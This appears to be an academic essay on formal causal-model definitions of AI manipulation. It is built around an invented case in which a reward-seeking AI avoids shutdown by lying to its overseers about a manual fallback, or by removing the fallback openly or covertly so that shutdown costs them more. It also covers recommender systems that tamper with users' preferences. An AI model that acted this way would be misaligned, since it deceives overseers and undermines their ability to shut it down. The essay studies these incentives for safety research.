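# Causal-model definitions of AI manipulation and the case of changing a human's options

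## Causal influence diagrams and a worked shutdown case

Causal influence diagrams are graphs that AI researchers use to work out what a system has an incentive to influence, and some researchers have also used them to define manipulation. The usual example is a recommender system that shifts its users' opinions to get more clicks. In a less familiar case, everyone's beliefs stay accurate. Suppose an AI makes its own shutdown more damaging, for instance by ending the manual process that would otherwise take over its work. Its overseers, who can ask it to shut down, know how damaging a shutdown would now be, so they keep it running. Has the AI manipulated them?

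The question comes from work on whether people can correct advanced AI systems. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked that a "corrigible" AI, one that tolerates or assists outside correction, not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. Carey and Everitt (2023) then pointed out in *Human Control* that an AI that obeys every shutdown request can still avoid shutdown by "making itself indispensable".

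Besides the ban on manipulation, Soares and colleagues set three requirements. The AI should tolerate, and preferably assist, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It should tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tell the programmers. And it should preserve their ability to correct it as it builds new subsystems. An AI that ends the manual process and then obeys every request arguably meets all three as written, unless the manual process counts as a safety measure. The programmers can still switch it off, although they would lose something by doing so. Whether the proposal rules out this behavior therefore depends largely on the meaning of "manipulate", which the paper does not define.

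Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets the manipulation requirement aside and uses a narrower one, under which, in specified circumstances, the agent must not try to prevent shutdown requests. This prohibits an AI from abolishing the alternative in order to prevent a request, but not from abolishing it to save money, even if that accidentally prevents the request.

The exact boundary of the definition matters because a capable optimiser may exploit it. Soares and colleagues doubted that designers could make an AI safe by adding a penalty for deception to its objective, since the penalty would push the system to search for exotic ways of affecting its programmers' beliefs that fall outside the official definition. A penalty defined only over beliefs would leave an even wider gap, because the AI could change the facts while keeping the programmers' beliefs true.

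### Changing options and changing beliefs

Changing the overseers' beliefs alters what they think their choices would bring about without altering the facts, while changing their options alters what those choices would actually bring about. This distinction predates its use for AI. In *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants*, the bioethicists Mandava and Millum (2013) sort forms of influence into "altering perceptions" and "altering options". When Bill tells Anne that a broken bicycle is in perfect shape, he alters her perception of the bicycle but not its condition. A robber with a gun alters his victim's options by changing what will happen if she keeps her wallet. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for AI agents that influence one another, between deception, which supplies false premises, and coercion, which changes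 the penalties attached to the target's options.

Influence on either side of the line can be good or bad. Mandava and Millum put both honest persuasion and lying on the perception side, and both threats and ordinary offers, such as twenty dollars for washing a car, on the options side. Their closest match to the shutdown case is what they call circumstantial manipulation. Peter deliberately leaves his wallet at home and invites John to an expensive restaurant, where John pays for both of them. When the bill arrives, John may understand his situation perfectly, and paying may be the most reasonable thing he can do, but Peter wronged him earlier by lying to get him there.

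For them, whether an act is manipulation depends on whether it uses illegitimate means. Asking a colleague for a charitable donation in front of others is not manipulation if he happens to be in the break room anyway, but it is if the asker lured him there with a false promise of free cake. An AI that ends a manual process in full view has told no lie, so whether it manipulates depends on whether it had any right to end the process. It isn't obviously coercion in their sense either, because coercion involves a proposal to make someone worse off unless they comply, and this AI has changed the consequences of the human's options without proposing anything.

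Other philosophers disagree about whether changing a person's options can be manipulation. Joseph Raz, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* quotes, holds that manipulation "does not interfere with a person's options" and instead perverts the way the person decides. On that view, the AI may have done something wrong, but it did not manipulate the human. The same entry describes accounts on which manipulation can consist of pressure, such as nagging or emotional blackmail, where the manipulator penalizes refusal. A well-known definition by Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, which Mandava and Millum quote, covers changes both to a person's actual choices and to the person's perception of them. Since common usage doesn't settle the question, a formal definition has to take a side, and a causal model lets us see which side it takes.

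### The formal tools

A causal influence diagram is a directed graph of a decision problem, with no loops. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) created it by combining influence diagrams, which decision analysts had long used to help people choose well, with the structural causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They used the combination to predict what a system trained on a given objective would do, rather than to advise a decision-maker.

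A causal influence diagram has three types of node. A decision node represents a choice the agent makes, a utility node represents something the agent is trying to maximise, and structure nodes represent everything else of interest in the situation. An arrow into a structure node or a utility node means causal influence. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, means that the agent knows the value of the variable the arrow comes from when it chooses. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, a plain-language introduction by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, gives an example covering a single step. The agent sees the current state and acts, the state and the action together determine the next state, and the next state determines the reward. The only information link runs from the current state to the action.

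The diagram for the recommender system needs three nodes. The posts the system shows are the decision D, the user's opinion O is a structure node, and clicks U are the utility. Arrows run from D to O, from O to U, and directly from D to U, because the posts shape the user's opinion and clicks depend on both the posts and that opinion.

The diagram shows which variables depend on which, but not how. A structural causal influence model adds this by giving every node except the decision a structural function, which computes the node's value from the nodes with arrows into it and one exogenous variable of its own. The exogenous variables stand for whatever the model leaves out. They are independent of each other and follow a known probability distribution. They are also the only source of randomness in the model, so once their values are fixed, everything else can be calculated. The decision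 node has no function until the agent chooses one. That function is the agent's policy, which maps what the agent observes to what it does and can include a random element. A policy is optimal if no other policy gives a higher expected total over the utility nodes.

The functions make two operations possible. The first is the intervention, written do(X = x), which replaces the function for X with the constant x and recomputes everything downstream, so X no longer depends on whatever used to determine it. This differs from observing that X equals x. Users who already hold an extreme opinion may differ from other users in many ways, whereas do(O = extreme) gives everyone the opinion and changes nothing that came before it.

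The second operation is the nested counterfactual, which sets one variable to the value it would have had under a different decision. Let d be a post the system could have shown instead of its usual one. First compute the opinion the user would have formed after seeing d. Then return to the usual post, set the opinion to that value by intervention, and compute the clicks. Everitt and colleagues write the result as $U_{O_d}$, the number of clicks on the usual post from a user whose opinion was shaped by d. The switch to d therefore affects the clicks only through the user's opinion, not directly.

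Nested counterfactuals make it possible to work out how much of a decision's effect travels through one particular variable, which is necessary for any causal definition of manipulation. The best-known incentive concept in this literature, the instrumental control incentive, is defined by comparing the utility under such a counterfactual with the utility the agent would otherwise expect.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the shape of a graph cannot reveal the relative strength of different incentives. That takes numbers.

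### The worked case

The following example is invented and does not appear in any of the cited works. Every figure computed from it is an original calculation.

An organisation runs an AI that may or may not have a fault. A manual process, the fallback, can take over the AI's work, and while it exists shutdown costs nothing. The AI makes one decision, D, before anyone knows whether the fault is there. The overseers then find out how well the AI is working and decide whether to ask for shutdown. The structural functions are these:

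- V, the value to the overseers of continued running, is +4 without a fault and −5 with one. Each has probability 1/2.
- K, the true cost of shutdown, is 0 with the fallback and 6 without it.
- M, the AI's report about the fallback, is either faithful or false. The one false report in the example is that the fallback has gone.
- B, the cost the overseers believe in, equals K if the report is faithful, because they can inspect the fallback for themselves. A false report defeats the inspection and sets B to 6.
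- H, the overseers' request, is 0 (shut down) if V is below −B, and 1 (carry on) otherwise.
- S, whether the AI runs, equals H, because the AI obeys. S = 0 means shutdown.
- R, the AI's reward, is 1 if it runs and 0 if it does not.
- U, the overseers' utility, is V if the AI runs and −K if it shuts down.

In the diagram, D has arrows into K and M, which both have arrows into B. B has an arrow into H, H has one into S, and S has arrows into R and U. V has arrows into H and U because the overseers both observe V and live with it. K also has an arrow into U. The diagram includes an arrow from D to V only if the AI can repair itself. The AI maximises only R, so R is the only utility node in its diagram, and the overseers' U is a structure node.

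The set-up is a small instance of what Carey and Everitt call a shutdown problem. In their general form, the AI makes one decision before the human's request and another after it, when it chooses whether to obey. They treat the request as a structure node because the analysis concerns the AI's choices, not the human's. Here the second decision is fixed so that the AI always obeys, which leaves D as its only choice. The AI cannot refuse to shut down or disable the off-switch, so it can try to stay on only by influencing the request.

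The case comes in six variants.

In the **baseline**, the AI keeps the fallback and reports truthfully. If the fault appears, V is −5 and shutdown carries no penalty, so the overseers ask for shutdown.

In the **false report** case, the AI keeps the fallback but tells the overseers that the fallback is gone. They believe that shutdown would mean a loss of 6, more than the loss of 5 from a faulty AI, so they let the AI run.

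In **open removal**, the AI actually removes the fallback, and everybody knows what would now be lost in a shutdown and that the AI caused this. The overseers make the same comparison, this time correctly.

**Concealed removal** is the same act, but when the overseers decide, they know that shutdown costs 6 and don't know that the AI caused this.

In the **side-effect removal** case, the AI has a different objective. Its reward is the 0.2 it saves by ending the fallback, and it gains nothing from continuing to run. It therefore ends the fallback, and the overseers, who learn the true cost, keep the AI on.

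In **repair**, the AI fixes the fault, which changes the −5 to +1, and leaves the fallback alone. The overseers have no reason to ask for shutdown in either case.

| Variant | True cost of shutdown, K | Believed cost, B | Request if the fault appears | AI's expected reward | Overseers' expected utility, U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | Shut down | 0.5 | 2 |
| False report | 0 | 6 | Carry on | 1 | −0.5 |
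| Open removal | 6 | 6 | Carry on | 1 | −0.5 |
| Concealed removal | 6 | 6 | Carry on | 1 | −0.5 |
| Side-effect removal | 6 | 6 | Carry on | 0.2 (the saving) | −0.5 |
| Repair | 0 | 0 | No fault left; carry on | 1 | 2.5 |

In the baseline, the overseers get 4 or 0 with equal probability, which averages 2. If a faulty AI keeps running, they get 4 or −5, which averages −0.5. With repair, they get 4 or 1, which averages 2.5. The saving in the side-effect variant counts only toward the AI's utility. Adding it to the overseers' utility would raise their average from −0.5 to −0.3 and change nothing else.

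The result does not depend on the exact figure of 6, since any shutdown cost of 5 or more keeps a faulty AI running. It is a stronger assumption that the overseers compare only V and B, which is why concealment does not change the numbers. Real overseers who learned that the AI had removed their alternative might well take this as a sign of worse to come and shut it down despite the cost of 6. The example omits such reactions to isolate the effect of the shutdown cost.

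If the reward-seeking AI could choose among all these acts, it would be indifferent between repairing its fault, lying about the fallback and destroying it, because each earns it exactly 1. Only the overseers' payoff differs, by 3, between repair and the other two acts.

### One outcome by two routes

False report and open removal differ only in the causal route to the outcome. In both cases, the overseers make the same choice, the AI collects the same reward, and the overseers end up with −0.5. Whether a definition of manipulation gives the two cases different verdicts therefore shows whether it takes the causal route into account.

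Interventions on H distinguish the two variants. Forcing a shutdown, do(H = 0), gives the overseers a utility of 0 in the baseline and after the false report, but −6 after open removal. Forcing the AI to continue, do(H = 1), gives an expected utility of −0.5 in all three cases. The false report therefore changes only the overseers' belief, while open removal changes what shutdown does. When the fault appears, the deceived overseers make a mistake that lowers their utility by 5, because shutdown would still have given them 0. The overseers who have lost the fallback make no mistake by running the faulty AI, since shutting it down would be worse.

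Repair also changes the human's options. It raises the expected value of letting the AI continue from −0.5 to 2.5 without making shutdown worse, much as an honest offer improves one of a person's alternatives. A definition that classified every change of options as manipulation would also include repair.

Open removal does pass through belief. The overseers respond to the missing fallback because they know about it, and their believed cost rises from 0 to 6 just as it does after the lie. What sets the two apart is that in open removal the belief follows the facts. Nested counterfactuals pull the strands apart. Start from the baseline, where the AI's expected reward is 0.5, and replace one variable at a time with the value it would have had under another decision:

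| Variable replaced in the baseline | AI's expected reward with the value from the false report | AI's expected reward with the value from open removal |
|---|---|---|
| True cost of shutdown, K | 0.5 | 1 |
| Report, M | 1 | 0.5 |
| Believed cost, B | 1 | 1 |

The AI gains from lying only through its effect on the report, and from removal only through its effect on the true cost. Both paths lead to the overseers' belief, B, and are identical from there on. Checking for manipulation at B or H therefore gives the same result in both variants, which differ only upstream of B.

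In the formal part of *Corrigibility*, Soares and colleagues model manipulation of the shutdown request itself. A manipulative action is worse than a default action by the AI's ordinary objective, but it makes the programmers less likely to press the shutdown button, "by deceiving the programmers or by physically preventing them". Let $v(a)$ be the value of action $a$ to the AI if nobody presses the button, and $p(a)$ the probability that somebody does. An action $a^-$ is manipulative in this sense if $v(a^-) < v(a^*)$ and $p(a^-) < p(a^*)$, where $a^*$ is the default action. Soares and colleagues prove that an AI will take such an action whenever its utility for shutting down on request is set too low.

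The worked case fits once removing the fallback slightly lowers the AI's reward for running, say from 1 to 0.9. If $c$ is the AI's reward for an obeyed shutdown, the AI's expected reward is 0.5 + 0.5$c$ at baseline and 0.9 with the fallback removed, so it prefers removal whenever $c$ is below 0.8. In the case as described, $c$ is 0, so the AI has a strong incentive to remove the fallback.

But if repair carries the same 0.1 penalty, it fits the pattern equally well, because the AI accepts a penalty and the probability of a request falls from one half to zero. Soares and colleagues acknowledge that the two inequalities are neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation, and mention an agent that takes extra trouble to make a subsystem correctable, which reassures its programmers. The pattern can also miss cases. If removing the fallback carries no penalty, as in the original numbers, the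 first inequality fails and the removal no longer counts as manipulation. The AI's penalties and the frequency of shutdown requests are therefore not enough to distinguish repair from removal.

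## The view that any incentive to control the overseers' decision is the problem

An AI that receives more reward when its overseers decide one way has an incentive to push them that way, whether by lying to them or by changing their situation. On the most cautious view of manipulation, designers should look for that incentive and treat it as the problem, instead of waiting to see which method the AI picks. Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey, Eric Langlois, Shane Legg and colleagues supplied the mathematics for this view in a series of papers from 2019 onwards, though their own claims are weaker. In the worked case, the AI earns reward only while it runs, and the overseers decide whether it runs, so on this view the problem exists before the AI has done anything.

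The main attraction of incentive analysis is that it can reveal a problem early, whereas a behavioural test can catch only a system that has already found a way to influence its overseers. It also doesn't require tools for interpreting a network's internals, but it does need a causal graph and an objective. Designers often know both, because the causal relationships often follow from their own design choices, as Carey (2024) observes in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*. Everitt, Fox and colleagues similarly argue in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that incentives help predict what a system will do, even for people who don't fully understand its internal workings. One analysis can also cover every model that a given training method might produce.

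The analysis is limited by its assumption that the agent is competent. It describes what an optimal agent would do, but a weak system may never discover the strategy that its objective rewards.

### From intervention incentives to control incentives

The earliest version of the idea measured what an agent would like to control. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, said that an agent has an intervention incentive on a variable X if it could earn more by also setting X however it pleased. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be the agent's total utility (R in the worked case), $\pi$ its policy and $g$ a replacement for the rule that determines X. The condition is then

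$$\max_{\pi,\,g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}_{g}] \;>\; \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}].$$

This condition ignores whether the agent can affect X. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, objected that a chess program would count as having such an incentive for its opponent to resign immediately, even if none of its moves could make that happen. The older concept therefore includes incentives that do not shape what an agent does.

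The old condition goes wrong in a second way in the shutdown case. An AI that can only keep to the baseline earns 0.5 but would earn 1 if it could set H itself, so it has an intervention incentive on H. An AI that can also lie about the fallback already earns 1, the most it can get, so it has no such incentive. The condition therefore flags the AI that cannot influence the request and misses the one that is about to, because an intervention incentive depends on what an agent would gain from control it lacks. (All figures for the shutdown case are original calculations.)

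Carey and colleagues replaced it with what they called a control incentive. There is a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is some decision context $z$ (a set of observations with non-zero probability) and some alternative decision $d$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid z] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U} \mid z].$$

The right-hand side is the utility the agent expects from behaving optimally. The left-hand side is a nested counterfactual in which the agent still behaves optimally, but X takes the value it would have had under $d$. If the two sides differ, the agent's influence on X affects its utility. The chess program now passes because, if no available move affects whether the opponent resigns, resignation takes the same value under every $d$.

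In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues renamed the concept the instrumental control incentive and attached it to a particular decision context, where the 2020 version required only that some context exist. They also didn't specify whether the condition must hold for some $d$ or for every $d$. The sensible reading is "for some $d$", as in 2020, because one possible $d$ is whatever the optimal policy does anyway, and substituting that changes nothing. A small ambiguity remains over whether the same $d$ must work for every optimal policy, but both readings give the same results in the shutdown case. The AI there observes nothing before it acts, so there is only one context, and the baseline serves as the alternative decision throughout. Carey's thesis extends the definition from single variables to sets of variables, which matters below.

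All three versions of the formula require a difference in expected utility, but it can be in either direction. Suppose the AI earned a bonus of 0.8 for disclosing a second defect, and the disclosure led the overseers to shut it down every time. It would disclose, since 0.8 is more than the baseline's 0.5. If H went back to its baseline value, the AI would get 1.3 instead of 0.8, so by the definition there is an incentive on H. Yet the AI's influence on H lowers its utility by 0.5, and it would rather not have that influence. Carey's explanation of the concept is narrower than the formula and covers only influence that is instrumental to achieving utility.

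Moving from what an agent would want to control to what it can use as a means also had a drawback. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues thought it useful to identify incentives to control even variables that the agent supposedly cannot influence, because a model of the world may be wrong about what the agent can influence. Their example is the Super Mario game environment, which runs arbitrary code if a player enters the right sequence of moves, so a game-playing agent could in principle rewrite its own score. A designer who didn't know this would draw no arrow from the agent's moves to the scoring mechanism, and the newer test would then detect no incentive to control that mechanism.

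### Reading the incentive off the graph

The definition needs numbers, but a simple check on the graph can often settle the matter without them. A causal influence diagram with one decision permits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node:

$$D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow \mathcal{U}.$$

The first half of the theorem is that the criterion is *sound*, meaning that if no such path exists, no model with that graph contains the incentive. Without the path, either the decision cannot affect X, so X takes the same value under every $d$, or X cannot affect utility. In both cases, the two sides of the formula are equal.

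The criterion is also *complete*, meaning that it rules out the incentive whenever the graph alone could do so. To prove this, Carey and colleagues built an example for any graph that has such a path. Every variable on the path copies the one before it, and every other variable is 0. Utility therefore equals the agent's choice of 0 or 1, so the agent chooses 1. If the agent still chose 1 but X took the value it would have had under a choice of 0, X would be 0, and so would every variable after it on the path, including utility.

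When a graph permits an incentive, completeness guarantees only that some model with that graph has it. The model that describes the real system may not, so the graph can rule out an incentive but never prove that one is present. Carey adds that nobody has yet established how often an incentive exists when the graph permits it.

In the shutdown diagram, K, M, B, H and S all lie on directed paths from D to R, as does V if the AI can repair itself, so the graph permits an incentive to control each of them. The overseers' utility, U, is not on such a path because no arrow leads from U towards R. The criterion therefore rules out any incentive to raise or lower the overseers' welfare as such, though the AI may still affect them while pursuing something else.

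The check can also guide design. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues considered a question-answering system that earns reward for correct predictions. People read its answers and act on them, so the system can make a prediction come true by announcing it. For instance, a forecast of bankruptcy can frighten off investors. Stuart Armstrong's proposed counterfactual oracle uses a coin toss to choose between two modes. In one, people read the answer and the reward is always 0. In the other, nobody reads the answer and the system earns its reward for accuracy. Under the older concept, the system still has an incentive on the state of the world in the second mode, since it would benefit from controlling it. Under the newer criterion, it has no such incentive in either mode. When people read the answer, the state of the world can't affect the reward. When nobody reads it, the answer can't affect the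 state of the world.

### Recommender systems

In the recommender diagram, the user's opinion sits on a path from posts to clicks, so the graph permits an incentive to influence it. Carey and colleagues suggest that making a user more emotional could increase clicks, because the user may become easier to predict and better predictions lead to more clicks. They proposed rewarding the system instead for the clicks predicted from the user's *original* opinions. The system may still change the user's opinions, but doing so does not increase its reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) later generalised this kind of remedy in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*.

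*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), by Evans and Kasirzadeh, used causal influence diagrams to define "user tampering" and to identify how recommenders trained by reinforcement learning could learn to do it. They also argued that remedies for similar tampering problems would not work here. They then built a simple simulation of media recommendation and used it to train a standard Q-learning algorithm, which learns from experience how much reward to expect from each action. The algorithm learned a policy that affected the simulated users' content preferences.

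The experiment is useful evidence that an incentive in a causal graph can lead to behaviour that nobody programmed. It is much weaker evidence about real platforms, because the researchers wrote the rules for how the simulated users responded. It shows that a learner will exploit a way to influence users' preferences when one exists, but it cannot show how strong that influence would be on real people.

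Carey's thesis raises a difficulty that applies to Q-learning in particular. If the whole Q-learner is the agent, the future state of its environment lies between its decision and its reward, so the graph permits an incentive to control that state. If the agent is only the part of the program that picks the action with the highest predicted reward, the incentive disappears, because the prediction depends on the present state and the action, and the future state no longer lies on any path to that part's utility. The physical system is the same under both descriptions, and its influence on the future can be just as finely tuned to its reward. An analyst can therefore remove an incentive from the graph by redrawing the boundary of the agent, which weakens the claim that the graph will reveal danger in advance.

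### The incentives in the shutdown case

Suppose first that the AI can choose only between the baseline and one other action. The other action always gives a reward of 1, while the baseline gives 0.5, so the only optimal policy is to take the other action. To apply the definition, we keep that action fixed, return one variable to its baseline value and recompute the expected reward. The AI has an incentive to control that variable if the result differs from 1. The nested counterfactuals in the previous section went in the opposite direction, from the baseline towards the other actions.

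| Optimal action | True cost, K | Report, M | Believed cost, B | Value of running, V | Request, H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False report | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Removal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Repair | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

After removal, if K is reset to 0, the overseers inspect the fallback, learn that shutdown is free, and ask for it when the fault appears, so the AI's expected reward falls to 0.5. Resetting M to its baseline value changes nothing, because the report was already faithful. After a false report, resetting K has no effect because K never changed, but resetting M to an honest report would restore the correct belief and bring back the shutdown. After repair, only resetting V makes a difference.

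The AI has an incentive to control H in all three rows. The rows differ in the upstream variables through which it influences H: M and B for the lie, K and B for removal, and V for repair. Open and concealed removal share a row because the diagram has no variable for whether the AI did the removing.

Now let the AI choose among all four actions. False report, removal and repair each earn 1, so each is optimal, and so is any random mixture of them. The definition requires the difference to appear under *every* optimal policy. In the table, this means that a variable keeps its incentive only if no entry in its column equals 1, provided that the newly available alternatives to the baseline don't disturb those entries. They don't:

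- **K** loses the incentive because lying is optimal. After a false report the overseers believe in a cost of 6 whatever the true cost is, so the AI runs whether K is 0 or 6.
- **M** loses it because removal is optimal. With the fallback gone, a faithful report and a false one both lead the overseers to believe in a cost of 6.
- **B** loses it because repair is optimal. The repaired AI is worth 4 or 1 to the overseers, who keep it running whether they think shutdown costs 0 or 6.
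- **V** loses it because lying is optimal, and removal would do just as well. Either way the believed cost is 6, and even a value of −5 doesn't lead to a shutdown request.
- **H** keeps it. Whichever optimal action the AI takes, restoring the baseline request brings back shutdown when the fault appears and cuts the expected reward to 0.5. A mixture of the three actions gives the same result.

So with these numbers, the AI has an incentive to control the request (and S and R, which follow directly from it) but nothing upstream, although the graph permitted an incentive at every step. An analyst who tested only the true cost of shutdown would conclude that the AI has no incentive to touch the fallback, even though removing it is one of the AI's best options. Carey and colleagues similarly warned that the absence of an incentive to control one variable means little in practice if an incentive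 to control another would lead to the same decisions.

Testing several variables together partly solves the problem. If B and V both return to their baseline values, the AI's reward falls to 0.5 under every optimal policy, so there is an incentive on the pair that isn't on either variable alone. Testing K and V together is not enough to show an incentive, because an AI that lies can still mislead the overseers about the cost. The result for B and V shows that the AI must influence either what the overseers believe about the cost or how well it performs, but it doesn't show which.

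The results for variables upstream of H also depend on which actions are available and how they are penalized. Without repair, B regains its incentive, because both remaining optimal actions work through belief. Oddly, then, giving an AI an honest way to keep running removes its incentive on belief, even though it could still lie and do just as well. Small penalties can also restore the incentive. If the penalty is 0.1 for repair and 0.05 for lying, removal becomes the only optimal action, and K and B carry the incentive again. If lying has the smallest penalty instead, M replaces K. The result for H is the same in all these cases.

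### Consequences for the fallback

The definition does not depend on truth or belief. An AI that removes the fallback in full view of its overseers has the same incentive to control their request as one that lies to them, and the fact that they knew what they were doing does not exempt it. This is the view's greatest merit for anyone worried about AI systems that give people more to lose by switching them off.

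By the same reasoning, the test flags repair. An AI that fixes its own fault has the same incentive on H as one that removes the overseers' alternative, although repair leaves the overseers better off and removal leaves them worse off. The two cases differ upstream in the two-action problems, where the incentive is on V for repair and on K for removal. But someone still has to judge that working through V is acceptable and working through K is not, and the definition provides no basis for either judgement.

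It also describes a decision problem, so it cannot classify a single act. Suppose the AI removed the fallback. If its only alternative was the baseline, there was an incentive on K. If it could also have lied or repaired itself, there was no incentive on K, although the act and its effects are the same. Conversely, when all four actions are available, the incentive on H exists even if the AI chooses repair. Saying what an AI was aiming at requires a definition of intention, which compares the policy it chose with particular alternatives.

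The absence of an incentive does not guarantee safety either. In the side-effect variant, no path leads from H to the AI's saving, so the graph rules out an incentive on the request, but the overseers still lose their free shutdown. Utility indifference, a technique that compensates an AI when it receives a shutdown instruction, has the same limitation. Suppose the AI's reward is 1 whether it runs or obeys a request to stop. Its incentive on H disappears, because the overseers' decision no longer affects its reward. But if removing the fallback also saves it 0.2, removal is still its best option, giving it 1.2 instead of 1, and the overseers' expected value is again −0.5.

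### The tutor objection

Much useful work consists of influencing people. A mathematics tutor that earns reward when its students pass an exam must change what they understand. The path from its lessons through their understanding to their marks satisfies the criterion, and a competent tutor does have the incentive. Without it, the tutor would have no reason to teach. Carey and colleagues explained their definition with a similar case, in which a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online has a control incentive on attendance and on test performance. Few people would call the lecturer manipulative for that. If every incentive to influence a person were a problem, most of education would be a problem too, as would any attempt to persuade somebody with good evidence.

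The view is still too broad if it covers only the overseers' decision about the AI, although one could argue that a tutor has no business influencing that decision. A tutor that will lose its contract if its students fail has an incentive to influence the school's decision to renew, and it can do so by teaching well. Repair in the shutdown case has the same structure.

Even attempts to protect people trigger the test. Some researchers have proposed penalising an AI for changing its users' preferences, using an impact measure that compares users with how they would have been without the AI. In a post on reward hacking, Ward, Everitt and colleagues note that an AI with this penalty still has an incentive to influence preferences, because it benefits from keeping them as they would have been without it. It might discourage a user from developing new interests, for example. Adding a helper that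 warns people about manipulation doesn't remove the incentive either, because there is still a path from the AI's behaviour through the person's preferences to their feedback.

The better reply is that an incentive is a reason to investigate a system but doesn't prove that it manipulates anyone. This is closer to what the researchers wrote. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues say that their results identify which points of influence "need extra protection". Ward and colleagues use the graph of a recommender to identify an incentive to manipulate preferences, but they say it is unclear whether current systems manipulate anyone. Carey and colleagues also kept some incentives on purpose. Their redesigned recommender still has an incentive to raise the predicted clicks, because otherwise it would have no reason to show people anything they like.

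The analysis is useful as a warning in the shutdown case. The incentive on H means that the AI stands to gain from anything that prevents a request, and the graph shows where it could act. One of those places is the fallback, the manual process. The organisation can put that process beyond the AI's control, which deletes the arrow from D to K and prevents the AI from removing the fallback, even if no one has yet seen it do so. The organisation would presumably keep the arrow to V, since it wants faults fixed.

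The reply weakens the view, though. An AI that gains from staying in use will almost always have some incentive to control the decision to keep it. The warning therefore applies to good and bad systems alike, and the people who investigate it need another standard to distinguish removal from repair.

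## The view that manipulation is intentional and covert influence

An AI that repairs its own fault has the same incentive to control its overseers' decision as one that destroys their alternative. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the AI aims to change the person and whether the person can see what it is doing. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reviewed work on manipulation from other fields and found that definitions depend on four factors: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

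In the abstract, they propose defining a manipulative system as one that "acts as if" it had an incentive to change people, or other agents, and pursued it covertly and intentionally. The preprint server still shows that abstract with the latest revision, from October 2023. In the revised text, which is the published version, they give no definition of their own. They map the four axes, discuss objections to including each one, and say that no consensus definition exists. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) used the abstract's definition in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, where they proposed clearer wording for the Act.

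The difference matters because the definition uses only three of the axes. It leaves out harm, so an AI could manipulate people for their own good. The published version doesn't settle whether that is possible.

### The four axes

In the sense that Franklin and colleagues take from the paper, a system has an *incentive* for a behaviour if the behaviour increases the system's reward during training. For example, a recommender system may have an incentive to make its users more predictable. The causal diagrams of the previous section can help find such incentives, but they describe what an optimal agent would do, which may differ from what training rewarded. If an AI never encountered a removable fallback during training but learned a general habit of keeping itself in use, it would have no trained incentive to remove a fallback, yet it might do so the first time it could. This is a reason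 not to strictly require a training incentive, and the abstract's definition avoids that requirement by using the words "acts as if".

Intent separates a systematic pattern of influence from an accident. Carroll and colleagues wanted a test based on behaviour alone. They propose that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective, even if it doesn't reason as a human does. Franklin and colleagues make this more definite by adding four conditions from earlier work on what it means for an AI to aim at an outcome through an action. The AI must have had other actions available, be able to recognise the outcome when it happens, predict that the action will lead to the outcome, and benefit from the outcome.

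The reward-seeking AI that removes the fallback meets all four conditions. It could have kept the fallback, it can detect whether a shutdown request arrives, it predicts that removal will prevent one, and it gains 0.5 in expected reward. (The shutdown figures are again original calculations.) The AI in the side-effect variant may meet the first three conditions but fails the fourth, because it gains nothing from continuing to run. The obvious objection to requiring intent is that the overseers lose just as much in both cases. Another is that a company could escape blame by never examining what its system plans. When the AI gains in both ways, these four conditions aren't enough to separate a deliberate removal from a side effect. Formal definitions of intention in structural models address that problem.

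*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of the specific ways in which an AI is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Because the definition includes behaviour, a change of options can be covert. An AI that ends the fallback may leave its overseers' values and reasoning unchanged, but it is still trying to change what they do. One could measure covertness by asking people what they think the system is doing and comparing their answers with the facts. Franklin and colleagues suggest that an AI is less likely to act covertly towards someone who understands how it operates.

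*Harm* is the fourth axis, and measuring it requires a decision about what to compare the outcome with.

### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

Carroll and colleagues also classify influence by whether the person is aware of it and assents to it. Someone who is aware of the influence counts as persuaded if they assent and coerced if they do not. Manipulation seems to require that the influence be covert.

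By this rule, the false report and the concealed removal may both count as manipulation. Overseers who believe the false report don't know that the AI is steering them, and after a concealed removal they don't know that the AI had any part in removing the option. Open removal counts as coercion if the overseers don't agree to it. In the side-effect variant, the AI isn't trying to influence anyone, so the rule doesn't apply.

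For influence to count as persuasion, the overseers must assent to the influence itself, in this case the ending of the fallback. Their later choice is not enough. When the fault appears, they knowingly keep the AI running because −5 is better than −6. If that choice counted as assent, openly removing the fallback would be persuasion, and so would a robbery in which the victim sensibly hands over the wallet. Overseers have assented if they agreed in advance to retire the manual process, knowing that this would make shutdown a worse option, but not if they learned of it afterwards, however reasonable their later decision. Repair that the overseers know about and welcome also counts as persuasion, though the word is slightly odd here because nobody argued with them.

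The coercion label also needs checking. Carroll and colleagues use the philosopher Allen Wood's account of coercion, in which a coerced person has only one option left. They illustrate power over a choice set with a search engine. Users choose among the results they get, so an engine that leaves out a page has in practice removed it from many people's choices. A user who heard of the page elsewhere could still visit it, so the engine restricts choice largely by limiting what people know. Ending the fallback restricts choice more literally, since no amount of information would bring the free shutdown back.

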